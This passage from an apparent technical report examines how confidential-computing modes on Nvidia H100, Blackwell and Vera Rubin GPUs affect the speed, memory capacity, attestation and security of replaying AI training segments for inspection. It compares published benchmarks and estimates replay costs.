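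In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) measured larger losses when one H100 served several models in turn and had to keep loading new weights. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential mode off, so confidential mode cut it by 31% to 41%. They attribute the loss mainly to the encryption and decryption needed each time a model is loaded.

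Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a Google Cloud machine with one 80 GB H100 and sent requests to two models at a fixed rate. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% for one model and 17.5% for the other. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the throughput in confidential mode, not by the throughput of the unprotected machine. They didn't profile the hardware, so they can't say which part of the system caused the slowdown. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity for similar machines.

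| Study | Work on one H100 | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.85% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Language-model inference, including Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Several models, loaded in turn | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |

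All of these figures are for inference. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of training or fine-tuning on a single H100 in confidential mode. The closest results come from groups of GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average when the GPUs encrypted the gradients they exchanged. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), training on eight newer GPUs lost 10% to 13% of its performance, entirely because of encrypted traffic between the GPUs, which a single GPU doesn't have.

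For this reason, training on one H100 should lose less than these groups did, and probably less than inference. During inference, the GPU sends data to the CPU for every token or group of tokens, whereas a training step on 32,768 tokens keeps the GPU busy for seconds and needs very little from the CPU. Lee and colleagues identify the CPU's encryption as the bottleneck in single-GPU training, but add that transfers between the CPU and GPU are infrequent.

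Checkpoints are the main exception. For a model with 5 billion weights, the state needed to resume training is about 60 GB, which would take 15 seconds to transfer at 4 GB per second. Moving the final state back for comparison would take another 15 seconds. The combined 30 seconds is less than 1% of an hour-long segment but 10% of a five-minute one. The parties would have to weigh this delay against the tighter check that short segments allow.

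### How large a model one H100 can train

The larger problem is memory. Training takes up far more than the weights alone, because most large runs use mixed precision. The GPU does most of its arithmetic on a 16-bit copy of the weights, which is faster, but individual updates are often so small that they would vanish when rounded to 16 bits. The optimizer therefore adds them to a 32-bit master copy. Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, usually in 32 bits each. That gives:

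| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 |
| Total | 14 |

The H100s that Gu and Wang used have 80 GB of memory each, so the largest model that fits is

80 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 14 bytes ≈ 5.7 billion parameters

This is an upper limit. It assumes that the program can use all 80 GB, although the driver and the unprotected part of memory take some of it. It also leaves out the gradients. If the program stores all of them at 2 bytes each before updating the weights, the total rises to 16 bytes per parameter and the limit falls to 5 billion parameters. An optimizer that kept its averages in fewer bits would need less memory, but a replay has to use the original run's optimizer.

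The program also has to store activations, the intermediate results it needs to compute the gradient. A model with 32 layers that represents each token as 3,072 numbers in each layer has about 3.6 billion parameters, which take up 58 GB at 16 bytes each. If the program saves only those 3,072 numbers per token in each layer, at 16 bits each, and recalculates the other activations as needed, the batch of 32,768 tokens adds about 6.4 GB. This model would fit, but a model of 5 billion parameters with the same batch probably wouldn't.

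Moving part of the data into the VM's memory would make room for a larger model, but the 4 GB per second link would make training very slow. If Adam's averages stayed in the VM's memory, the GPU could hold about 13 billion parameters at 6 bytes each. At every step, 107 GB of averages would have to cross the link in each direction, taking about 27 seconds each way. Without these transfers, the GPU could finish the step in a few seconds.

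Some fine-tuning needs much less memory than full training. A common method keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones. The fixed weights need just 2 bytes each, so a 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 60 GB. Full training of a 70-billion-parameter model needs 980 GB before gradients and activations, which requires at least 13 H100s.

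## Eight GPUs in one server, from Hopper to Blackwell

The next size up from a single GPU is usually a server with eight. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, including gradients. Eight B200s, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, have about 1,460 GB, which can hold at most 91 billion.

NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, joins the GPUs in such a server through switch chips called NVSwitches. Its traffic crosses the server's circuit boards, outside the GPU packages. A single GPU can keep the weights inside its package for a whole segment, but eight GPUs have to exchange secret data at every step. Blackwell's eight-GPU mode encrypts these exchanges, unlike Hopper's.

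### What crosses the links between GPUs

The data on the links depends on how the training program splits the work:

| Method | What each GPU holds | What crosses NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the weights | Gradients |
| Sharded data parallelism | A share of the weights | Weights and gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Activations |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | Activations of the tokens sent to those experts |

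Expert parallelism applies only to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many groups of weights. A dense model uses all its weights for every token.

The GPUs combine their partial results through collective communication. The most common type in data and tensor parallelism is the all-reduce, in which every GPU contributes a list of numbers and receives the elementwise sum of all the lists. NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, normally arranges the GPUs in a ring. Each of the n GPUs cuts its list into n chunks. In each of n − 1 rounds, every GPU sends a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. Each GPU then has the finished sum for one chunk, and the GPUs pass the finished chunks around the ring for another n − 1 rounds until every GPU has all of them.

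If the links are encrypted, a GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives in each of the 2(n − 1) rounds of an all-reduce. That makes 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU, or 28 with eight GPUs.

### Why Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted

Hopper has no encryption hardware on its NVLink connections, so the copy engines would have to encrypt the traffic. NVIDIA explains in *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, a description of its attestation software for eight-GPU servers, that sending the data through the copy engines adds delay and can slow some programs.

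Lee and colleagues found an average 8.68-fold slowdown when they emulated confidential training on four GPUs. They used an emulation because Nvidia hadn't released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs. They wrote their own encryption programs for the GPU and added them to ordinary data-parallel training. To check the emulation, they ran the same programs on one GPU and compared the times with those of a real H100 in confidential mode. The times differed by 1.3% on average for language models and by up to 16% for image models.

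The largest slowdown was for GPT-2 XL, an old language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs. The training software sent the gradients in small portions as soon as they were ready, which normally saves time because the GPUs can keep calculating while they communicate. But this required 142 all-reduces per step, which took 1,704 cryptographic operations per GPU. With portions of about 400 MB, the slowdown fell to 3.03 times. Lee and colleagues' programs used the GPU's arithmetic units rather than Nvidia's copy engines, which might have performed quite differently.

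Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, treats NVLink as trusted and leaves it unencrypted. When Nvidia announced the mode's general release, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

### How Protected PCIe works

In Protected PCIe mode, the host assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches to one confidential VM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs goes through encrypted bounce buffers, as with a single H100, but traffic between the GPUs is in plaintext. The mode works only on air-cooled Hopper servers with exactly this layout.

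The attestation covers more than for a single GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, it checks that all the GPUs are in Protected PCIe mode, the switches are properly configured, and the connections between the devices match the expected layout. The host therefore shouldn't be able to add an extra device to the GPU network. But a passive tap on the wiring would probably go unnoticed, because it changes neither firmware nor configuration.

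In its release notes, Nvidia (2025) lists several limits that would affect a replay. NCCL is the only communication library the mode supports, so a developer that wrote its own would have to change its training program. The mode also can't replace its encryption keys while the VM is running, so users who want new keys must shut down the VM and start another. Nvidia warns that an attacker with physical or administrator access could record the encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPUs and try to break the key. A replay could start a new VM between segments without losing any work.

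### When the inspector is the host

Suppose an inspector hosts a replay on eight H100s in Protected PCIe. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asks whether a physical attack could compromise the data on NVLink. The reply confirms that it could, and calls the mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It also lists three practical obstacles:

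- NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can record and decode its signals may be hard to obtain.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach that equipment.
- The modification might slow the connection or corrupt data, and the user might notice.

These obstacles, like those to tapping the H100's memory, would do less to stop a government. It could build or acquire the equipment and practise on its own training runs until the tap caused no errors, so the developer would see only a replay that ran normally.

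A successful tap could give the inspector most of what the developer wants to hide. In sharded data parallelism, the GPUs send one another the weights. In tensor parallelism, the inspector would collect the inputs and outputs of the model's layers for every token in the segment, which is probably enough to train a close copy. The developer could choose a method that exposes less, but a replay may have to split the work the same way as the original run to get the same numbers.

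With encrypted NVLink, the same tap would record only encrypted data. The inspector could still measure how much data the GPUs exchanged and when, which might reveal something about the model's structure. To get the weights, the inspector would have to attack the GPU packages or the server's own memory.

The danger is smaller when the developer is the host, since the weights are already on its premises. The developer could in principle alter the plaintext traffic so that an honest re-run ended at a false checkpoint. But that seems far-fetched, because it would have to change an enormous volume of data in real time in exactly the right way. According to Lee and colleagues, Nvidia's design for encrypted links uses AES-GCM, whose tags would expose such changes.

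### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for NVLink, so the traffic doesn't have to pass through the copy engines. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, says the hardware runs at close to the link's full speed and that performance will not degrade.

The software took longer to arrive. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with encrypted NVLink and up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM. But in its release notes from the same month, Nvidia still allowed only one GPU per VM on Blackwell and called this limit temporary. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink on version 590 of Nvidia's driver.

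| | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential VM | Exactly eight | Up to eight |
| Traffic between CPU and GPUs | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or, with a compatible CPU, directly |
| Traffic between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Result of a tap on NVLink | Activations, gradients or weights | Encrypted data, its volume and timing |

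### The 2026 Blackwell benchmark

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* appears to contain the only published measurements of protected training on an eight-GPU Blackwell server. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, who wrote it, both work at Confidential.ai. Judging by its name and the paper's advice to operators, the company probably sells confidential AI services and would benefit if customers believed the protection slowed training very little.

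Asad and Grunseid used one server with two Intel processors and eight B200s. They ran each test twice with the same disks, files and GPUs, once in a confidential VM with the GPUs in confidential mode and once without protection. They restarted the server between runs because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a bad state. In an early test without a restart, a program seemed to lose 16% of its speed when the true loss was 2%.

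For training, they used Megatron, Nvidia's software for training large models, and two models of their own. One was a dense model with 41 billion parameters, split across the GPUs with tensor parallelism. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, split by expert. They trained the dense model in two number formats, 16-bit bf16 and 8-bit FP8.

| Model | Seconds per step, unprotected | Seconds per step, protected | Increase |
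|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion, bf16 | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion, FP8 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the overhead of protected training as 10% to 13%, which leaves out the FP8 result. They recommend using bf16 for confidential training instead. This makes sense for a new run, but a replay has to use the original run's number format, so the relevant overhead for a developer that trained in FP8 is 24%.

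The step times suggest that encrypted NVLink makes training on eight GPUs practical, especially compared with the 16-fold average slowdown that Lee and colleagues estimated for eight GPUs using software encryption. But these are three results from one server. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main inference test five times in each setting but report no repeats for training. Other researchers can't repeat the tests exactly, because the models are private.

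### A cost per command

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown from confidential mode to two mechanisms. The first is a fixed delay for every command the CPU sends to a GPU.

During a training step, the CPU sends the GPU a long series of commands, each of which starts a calculation such as multiplying two matrices. In confidential mode, the commands travel through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a small program that did little except send commands. Each command took 3.45 microseconds outside confidential mode and 15.7 in it. The extra 12 microseconds don't depend on the size of the calculation, so a program that starts many small calculations slows down most.

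They then tested a program that imitated a language model generating text, with about 181 commands per step. Each step took 2.64 milliseconds unprotected and 6.36 milliseconds protected, 2.4 times as long. When they recorded each step's commands in advance and sent them as one command, the protected step took only 4% longer than the unprotected one.

At 12 microseconds each, 181 commands should add 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured increase was 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per command. However, Asad and Grunseid describe 12 microseconds as a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds on a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode.

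This mechanism can cause most of the slowdown in inference. SGLang, a commonly used program for serving language models, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on one B200, mainly because confidential mode made it wait for each new token to travel back to the CPU before continuing. After Asad and Grunseid applied patches that removed the wait, the loss on one GPU fell below 1% in most tests, though those tests used a different model.

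Training should slow down much less, because the CPU can send the next few commands while the GPU is still working on a long calculation. Even if every command's delay added to the step time, the dense bf16 model would need about 60,000 commands per step to account for its extra 1.85 seconds. Asad and Grunseid don't report how many it used.

### A cost per byte between GPUs

The second mechanism is the encryption of NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured how fast four B200s could exchange data:

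| Operation | Unprotected | Protected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy engine, reading from another GPU | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12% |
| Arithmetic units, writing to another GPU | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% |

In an all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to every other GPU, as happens when a mixture-of-experts model distributes tokens. The reductions in the last two rows are recalculated from the speeds because Asad and Grunseid give both as 10%, which doesn't match their own numbers.

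This overhead grows with the amount of data. A larger batch doesn't reduce it per example, as it does the overhead per command, because the GPUs also send each other more activations. The total depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend waiting for data from one another. Tensor parallelism adds a lot of overhead because the GPUs have to combine their results at every layer.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to this encrypted traffic. The erroneous all-reduce figure, a 10% drop in speed, is too small to support that. It would make each exchange take 11% longer, so even a step made up entirely of all-reduces would take only 11% longer, and the dense bf16 model's steps took 13% longer. With the correct figure of 16%, each exchange takes about 19% longer, and encrypted traffic could account for the whole slowdown if the GPUs spent about 70% of an unprotected step on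 exchanges. That share is possible but high, and the paper has no breakdown of a training step to confirm it.

The FP8 result doesn't fit, because its 24% increase is larger than both the 19% expected for a step made up entirely of all-reduces and the 22% implied by the worst reduction in the table. Asad and Grunseid write that a step's overhead can't exceed the per-byte overhead, so by their own reasoning something else must have slowed the FP8 run.

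The paper attributes the FP8 result to the exchanges taking up a larger share of a shorter step. But the unprotected FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step, at 14.5 seconds against 13.95, which is odd because 8-bit arithmetic is meant to save time. Small messages are one possible cause of the FP8 result, since encryption raised the delay of a short write between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The overhead per command could also have contributed. The measured step times are therefore more reliable than the paper's explanation of them.

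The paper's introduction also gives the impression that Blackwell keeps data encrypted in the GPU's memory, but Asad and Grunseid list only NVLink, the command channel, and transfers to and from the CPU as encrypted. In its release notes, Nvidia advertises encrypted memory for one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, whose memory is outside the GPU package, but not for the B200. Asad and Grunseid state that they measured performance and did not check whether the protection works.

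### Nvidia's own figures

In a 2026 post on its developer blog, Nvidia claims that inference in confidential mode runs at "up to 98%" of unprotected speed. The company ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large mixture-of-experts model, on a server with B300s, an upgraded version of the B200. It tested 14 combinations of input length and number of simultaneous requests.

Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and by 3.9% on average. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98% of unprotected speed, so the "up to" figure in that claim describes the best results rather than typical ones.

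Asad and Grunseid's inference results are broadly similar to Nvidia's when the model writes long answers. For a different mixture-of-experts model on eight B200s, they found a loss of about 3% for answers of 2,048 tokens, but 14% for answers of 256. When they tested the same Qwen model as Nvidia, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, it lost 8.3% of its throughput, while Nvidia reported 1.0%. Much of the difference probably comes from answer length, which was 256 tokens in Asad and Grunseid's test and 1,024 in Nvidia's.

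The length of the answer matters because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the input and very little while they generate each new token. A longer answer spreads the overhead of processing the input over more tokens. Training resembles input processing, since it processes the whole batch at once and then goes back through all the layers to calculate the gradient.

Nvidia's post contains no training figures, so its 98% is weak evidence about a replay. The 11% to 24% in Asad and Grunseid's tests is a better guide.

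### Loading a checkpoint

Before a replay can start, the checkpoint has to reach the GPUs through the encrypted connection to the CPU. Asad and Grunseid give two different speeds for this connection on the same server. In a test of different transfer sizes, large transfers ran at about 10 GB per second. Elsewhere, they put the speed at 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. They don't explain the difference. The lower figure is close to the 4 GB per second that Nvidia gave for the H100.

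One processor core does all the encryption for each GPU, so adding threads doesn't speed up transfers. In tests, going from one thread to 16 cut the speed of transfers to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second. But each GPU has its own encrypted session, so eight GPUs can use eight cores.

Take the 41-billion-parameter dense model as an example. At 14 bytes per parameter, its weights and optimizer state take up

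41 × 10⁹ × 14 bytes ≈ 574 GB

or about 72 GB per GPU. If all eight GPUs load their shares at the same time, this takes about 7 seconds at 10 GB per second and 21 seconds at 3.5 GB per second. Leaving out the 16-bit working copy of the weights, which a GPU can recreate, would cut the transfer to 12 bytes per parameter.

Including the return trip at the end of the segment, the total is 14 to 41 seconds. That is at most about 1% of a one-hour segment and 14% of a five-minute one, close to the figures for a single H100.

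The VM also has to read the checkpoint from disk, decrypt it with the developer's key and calculate its hash. These steps may take longer, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure them. A single fast solid-state drive, reading about 7 GB per second, would need 82 seconds to read 574 GB. The host could shorten this by spreading the file over several drives.

The slower training steps also add little to the computation needed for inspection, because they affect only the segments that the inspector re-runs. If the inspector replays 3% of a run on the same type of GPU, a 13% slowdown raises the computation needed from 3% to about 3.4% of the original run, and a 24% slowdown raises it to about 3.7%.

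Model size is a much tighter limit. A model with more than about 91 billion parameters needs more than one B200 server, and the servers must exchange data over a network, where confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs and network cards.

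## Beyond one server, to Vera Rubin racks and clusters

Many models are too large for one server. At 14 bytes per parameter, eight B200s can hold the weights and optimizer state of about 105 billion parameters, not counting gradients. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. A trillion parameters take up

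10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 TB

or 16 TB with the gradients. Eleven B200 servers have barely that much GPU memory, so a replay would need at least twelve to leave room for activations.

Confidential mode joins at most eight Blackwell GPUs in one enclave, so twelve servers would be twelve separate enclaves that send each other secret data over a network the host controls.

### The detour between servers

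Large training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access) to send data between servers. The sending server's network card reads directly from GPU memory, and the receiving server's card writes directly into the memory of a GPU there. The CPUs set up the transfer, but the data doesn't pass through them. Confidential mode blocks these direct transfers, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The network card is outside the enclave, and a GPU that let it read protected memory would also be open to the host.

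The data has to go through both CPUs instead:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer. The confidential VM collects it and decrypts it.
2. The VM encrypts the data again for the journey and puts it in memory that the network card can read.
3. The VM on the other server decrypts the data, encrypts it with a key that its own GPU holds, and places it in another bounce buffer.
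4. The receiving GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

Before any of this, each VM has to check the other's attestation report. Otherwise the host could connect a VM to an ordinary machine and read everything the VM sent.

The link between CPU and GPU limits the detour to about 10 GB per second for each GPU, or 3.5 GB by the lower of Asad and Grunseid's two figures. B200 servers usually have a network card of 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second for each GPU, and NVIDIA lists its newest card, the ConnectX-9, at 1.6 terabits (200 GB) per second. Even at 10 GB per second, the detour is 5 to 20 times slower than these cards allow. This is an estimate, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers.

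### How much the detour slows training

The effect depends on how the developer split the work between servers. Rough estimates for a trillion-parameter model on twelve servers (96 GPUs) show how much. They assume a batch of a million tokens for each copy of the model and a link speed of 10 GB per second.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a dense model needs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for this batch. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, B200s performed about 550 trillion operations per second, apparently per GPU, when training a dense model in confidential mode. At that speed, 96 GPUs would take 114 seconds.

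| Method of splitting work between servers | Data through each GPU's link to the CPU, per step | Time for that data | Time for the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism, dense model | 25 GB | 2.5 s | 114 s |
| Data parallelism, eight copies of the dense model | 73 GB | 7.3 s | 114 s |
| Expert parallelism, mixture-of-experts model | 80 GB | 8 s | 6 s |

In pipeline parallelism, each server holds a block of neighbouring layers and passes its activations to the next server. If the model represents each token as 25,000 16-bit numbers, the activations between two blocks come to 50 GB. A server in the middle of the model receives 50 GB and sends 50 GB in the forward pass, then does the same in the backward pass, when the GPUs calculate the gradient. Its eight GPUs share this 200 GB of traffic, and the delay adds only about 2% to the step.

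In the data-parallel example, each of eight groups of twelve servers holds a full copy of the model, and the groups combine their gradients with an all-reduce. This adds 7.3 seconds, or about 6%. The amount of gradient data doesn't depend on the batch size, so if each copy processed only 100,000 tokens, the same 7.3 seconds would be added to an 11-second calculation.

The last row assumes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token, with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per token. It calculates much faster than the dense model, but each token's activations travel to an expert and back at every layer. Even if each token is sent to only one expert per layer, the step takes more than twice as long. Most such models use several experts per token, which could make the step take five or ten times as long.

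Developers normally avoid this by keeping expert and tensor parallelism among GPUs connected by NVLink. A replay of a run on eight-GPU servers could do the same. But many developers train on Nvidia's Blackwell racks, in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs. Replaying a run from one of those racks on eight-GPU servers would require sending much of the NVLink traffic through the detour.

The detour also affects security, because VMs on several servers decrypt activations or gradients in CPU memory at every step. The CPU encrypts that memory, but a host can reach it more easily than the memory inside a GPU package. On a single server, the weights stay inside the GPU packages except when the VM loads or saves a checkpoint.

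### How TDISP and IDE would remove it

Two industry standards for PCIe would let devices exchange data directly without leaving the enclave. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) has the hardware at each end of a PCIe link encrypt and check everything that crosses it, so a processor core no longer does the work. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) sets out how a confidential VM accepts a device into its enclave. In simplified form:

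1. The VM opens an encrypted session with the device and checks its identity and firmware, much as it checks a GPU's attestation report now.
2. The device locks its configuration. If the host changes it afterwards, the device stops handling the VM's data.
3. The VM accepts the device, and the CPU then lets the device read and write the VM's private memory.

GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the enclave if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP. Asad and Grunseid expect that this would remove the detour.

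Support for direct access is still incomplete. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct access with TDISP and IDE as an alternative to bounce buffers, so Nvidia has planned for it. AMD's version for CPUs is SEV-TIO, and Intel's is TDX Connect. But the CPU, GPU, network card, drivers and operating system all have to support the standards, and Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that this support was "not yet shipping" for their system. No vendor appears to have shown protected transfers between network cards and GPU memory on a system that customers can buy.

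TDISP also stops at the network card, so the data needs separate protection on the cables and switches between servers. NVIDIA's design for protected containers does not cover network security outside the enclave, according to the company's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. NVIDIA's DOCA software does encrypt network traffic, at up to 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second and without using the host's CPU, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. A replay would have to keep the encryption keys out of the host's reach, so the network processor running DOCA would need its own attestation.

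### Seventy-two GPUs in one enclave

Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation offers another way to avoid the detour, by making the enclave larger. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, with all the GPUs connected by NVLink. Nvidia describes the whole rack as one security domain.

Nvidia could not have done this with its earlier Blackwell racks, which use its Grace CPU. In a comparison of the Grace and Vera CPUs, Nvidia lists confidential computing as supported only on Vera.

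Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, so the rack has

72 × 288 GB ≈ 20.7 TB

At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for about 1.3 trillion parameters, not counting activations. A one-trillion-parameter replay would leave 4.7 TB free. Each GPU also exchanges data over NVLink at 3.6 TB per second, twice the speed of Blackwell and hundreds of times the speed of the detour between servers.

The CPUs could make room for an even larger model. Each Vera has up to 1.5 TB of memory and a direct 1.8 TB-per-second connection to its GPUs. If Adam's averages stayed in CPU memory, the GPUs would hold only 8 bytes per parameter, enough for 2.6 trillion parameters. Moving the averages to the GPUs and back would take about a second per step at the Vera memory's top speed of 1.2 TB per second, assuming that confidential mode doesn't slow the connection. On a single H100, it would take nearly a minute for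 a far smaller model. Vera's memory is on removable modules, so a host with physical access could insert an interposer there.

### Nvidia's claims and the evidence for them

No independent test of Rubin's confidential mode appears to exist as of December 2026. VentureBeat reported in January that the rack encrypts every bus across its GPUs, CPUs and NVLink connections, but that claim comes from Nvidia's announcement.

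| Nvidia's claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One security domain covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections | Nvidia's own descriptions |
| The rack runs at close to unencrypted speed | No published measurements on Rubin; the "up to 98%" figure comes from inference on Blackwell |
| Customers can protect any model without changing code | Contradicted on Blackwell, where Asad and Grunseid had to patch serving software to avoid large losses |

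Further down the same product page, Nvidia qualifies the last claim, writing that "many supported workloads" need no code changes and that speed depends on the workload and configuration. Asad and Grunseid also found that Blackwell's confidential mode blocks multicast, which lets one GPU send the same data to several others at once. Some programs that use multicast for all-reduces have to switch to another method. If Rubin has the same restriction, a replay might have to combine numbers differently from the original run.

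Nvidia's descriptions also don't specify how the rack protects the GPUs' own memory. The company says the enclave covers GPU "execution, memory, and register states", which could mean that Rubin encrypts its memory or that a firewall blocks access to it, as on the H100. The difference matters to a developer whose replay runs in an inspector's building.

### Attesting a rack

An inspector checking a replay on one H100 needs a report from one CPU and one GPU. On a Vera Rubin rack, the reports have to cover 108 processors and the switches between them, and show that they are all in the same rack. Otherwise, a dishonest host might put a tampered GPU in the rack and send the inspector a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere.

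Nertney and Gilson (2026), both Nvidia engineers, addressed this in a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June. They announced they would cover Nvidia's "multi-node solution" for confidential computing and the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. The open problems they listed include inconsistent implementations by different companies, missing standards for attestation policies, and binding separate components to each other so that an attacker can't substitute one or relay another's reports.

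The "multi-node" solution may cover only a single rack. A node is one computer, such as one of the 18 trays in a Vera Rubin rack, each of which has four GPUs and two CPUs. A solution that joined only the trays of one rack would be multi-node, but it would not cover a run that needs several racks. The solution appears in the talk's abstract only in connection with attesting a single rack.

As of November 2026, Nvidia also offers Confidential Bare-Metal, in which an AI lab runs its models on dedicated machines at someone else's site and verifies the environment itself. Nvidia presents it as a way for frontier developers to expand across other companies' infrastructure. This resembles a replay hosted by the inspector, because in both cases the owner of the weights doesn't trust the owner of the building. However, Nvidia describes the lab as having full control of the software, which an inspector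 would need to check too. Nvidia does not say whether the protection extends over several racks.

### Who can get one

Vera Rubin racks are already common. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) dates their general release on Oracle's cloud to 27 October. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that racks are also running at Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and that the first production shipments brought Nvidia nearly $20 billion. By December, Nvidia was making more than 1,000 racks a month, its vice-president Ian Buck said at an event covered in MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*.

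It is much less clear whether a customer can rent a Vera Rubin rack with the rack-wide enclave switched on. Google announced its Vera Rubin machines in April as "bare-metal" instances, which give the customer the physical machine without Google's virtualisation software. Its new confidential GPU service, then in preview, used the much smaller RTX PRO 6000 card, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). Tech Edition lists Azure, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and others among cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, but doesn't specify the GPU generation.

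Parties to a treaty could buy racks instead of renting them, but they would still need Nvidia's drivers, reference values and certificates for confidential mode. They would also want outside researchers to examine the rack the way Gu and colleagues examined the H100.

### What a slow replay costs

On a single server, confidential mode adds little to the cost of inspection because the inspector replays only a sample. For the same reason, even a much larger slowdown is affordable. The computation needed for the replays, as a share of the original run, is

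cost = share of the run replayed × slowdown

| Slowdown | Replaying 1% of the run | Replaying 3% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 times (dense model on one B200 server) | 1.13% | 3.4% |
| 2 times | 2% | 6% |
| 5 times | 5% | 15% |

The developer's other training continues at full speed in every case. A fivefold slowdown matters more with the larger sample, because the resulting 15% overhead is close to the 20% that Shavit thought developers would resist.

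OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on an Oracle cluster of roughly 100,000 GPUs, according to 24/7 Wall St. Replaying 1% of a run on 100,000 GPUs at a fivefold slowdown, over the same number of weeks as the original run, would take 5,000 GPUs of the same type. They could replay many segments at once, because each segment starts from its own checkpoint. A segment that originally took an hour might take five hours or more, but an inspector checking a finished run can usually wait.

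Loading a larger model doesn't take much longer either, because all the GPUs load at once. To resume training a trillion-parameter model, 96 GPUs need to load 12 TB, or 125 GB each. At 10 GB per second per GPU, that takes about 13 seconds if the disks are fast enough.

An inspector could replay the trillion-parameter model on a single B200 server, though more slowly. The server would load a few layers, run the calculation, move the results out and load the next layers, so its eight GPUs could do the work of 96. For a batch of a million tokens, the calculation would take about 23 minutes. Moving about 39 TB of weights, optimizer state and saved activations through the encrypted links would add 8 minutes at 10 GB per second per GPU, or 23 minutes at 3.5. By this estimate, the replay would use 1.4 to 2 times the GPU time of an unbroken run, and a segment of 100 steps would take two to three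 days.

Nobody seems to have tried this inside a GPU enclave, and it would be difficult. Up to about 18 TB would have to be stored outside the GPUs, which is more than most servers have in CPU memory, so the VM would also have to write encrypted data to disk and read it back at every step. Someone would have to write the program that swaps the layers, and both sides would have to check it. The program would also have to add partial results in the same order as the original GPUs, because computers round after each addition and a different order can change the last digits.

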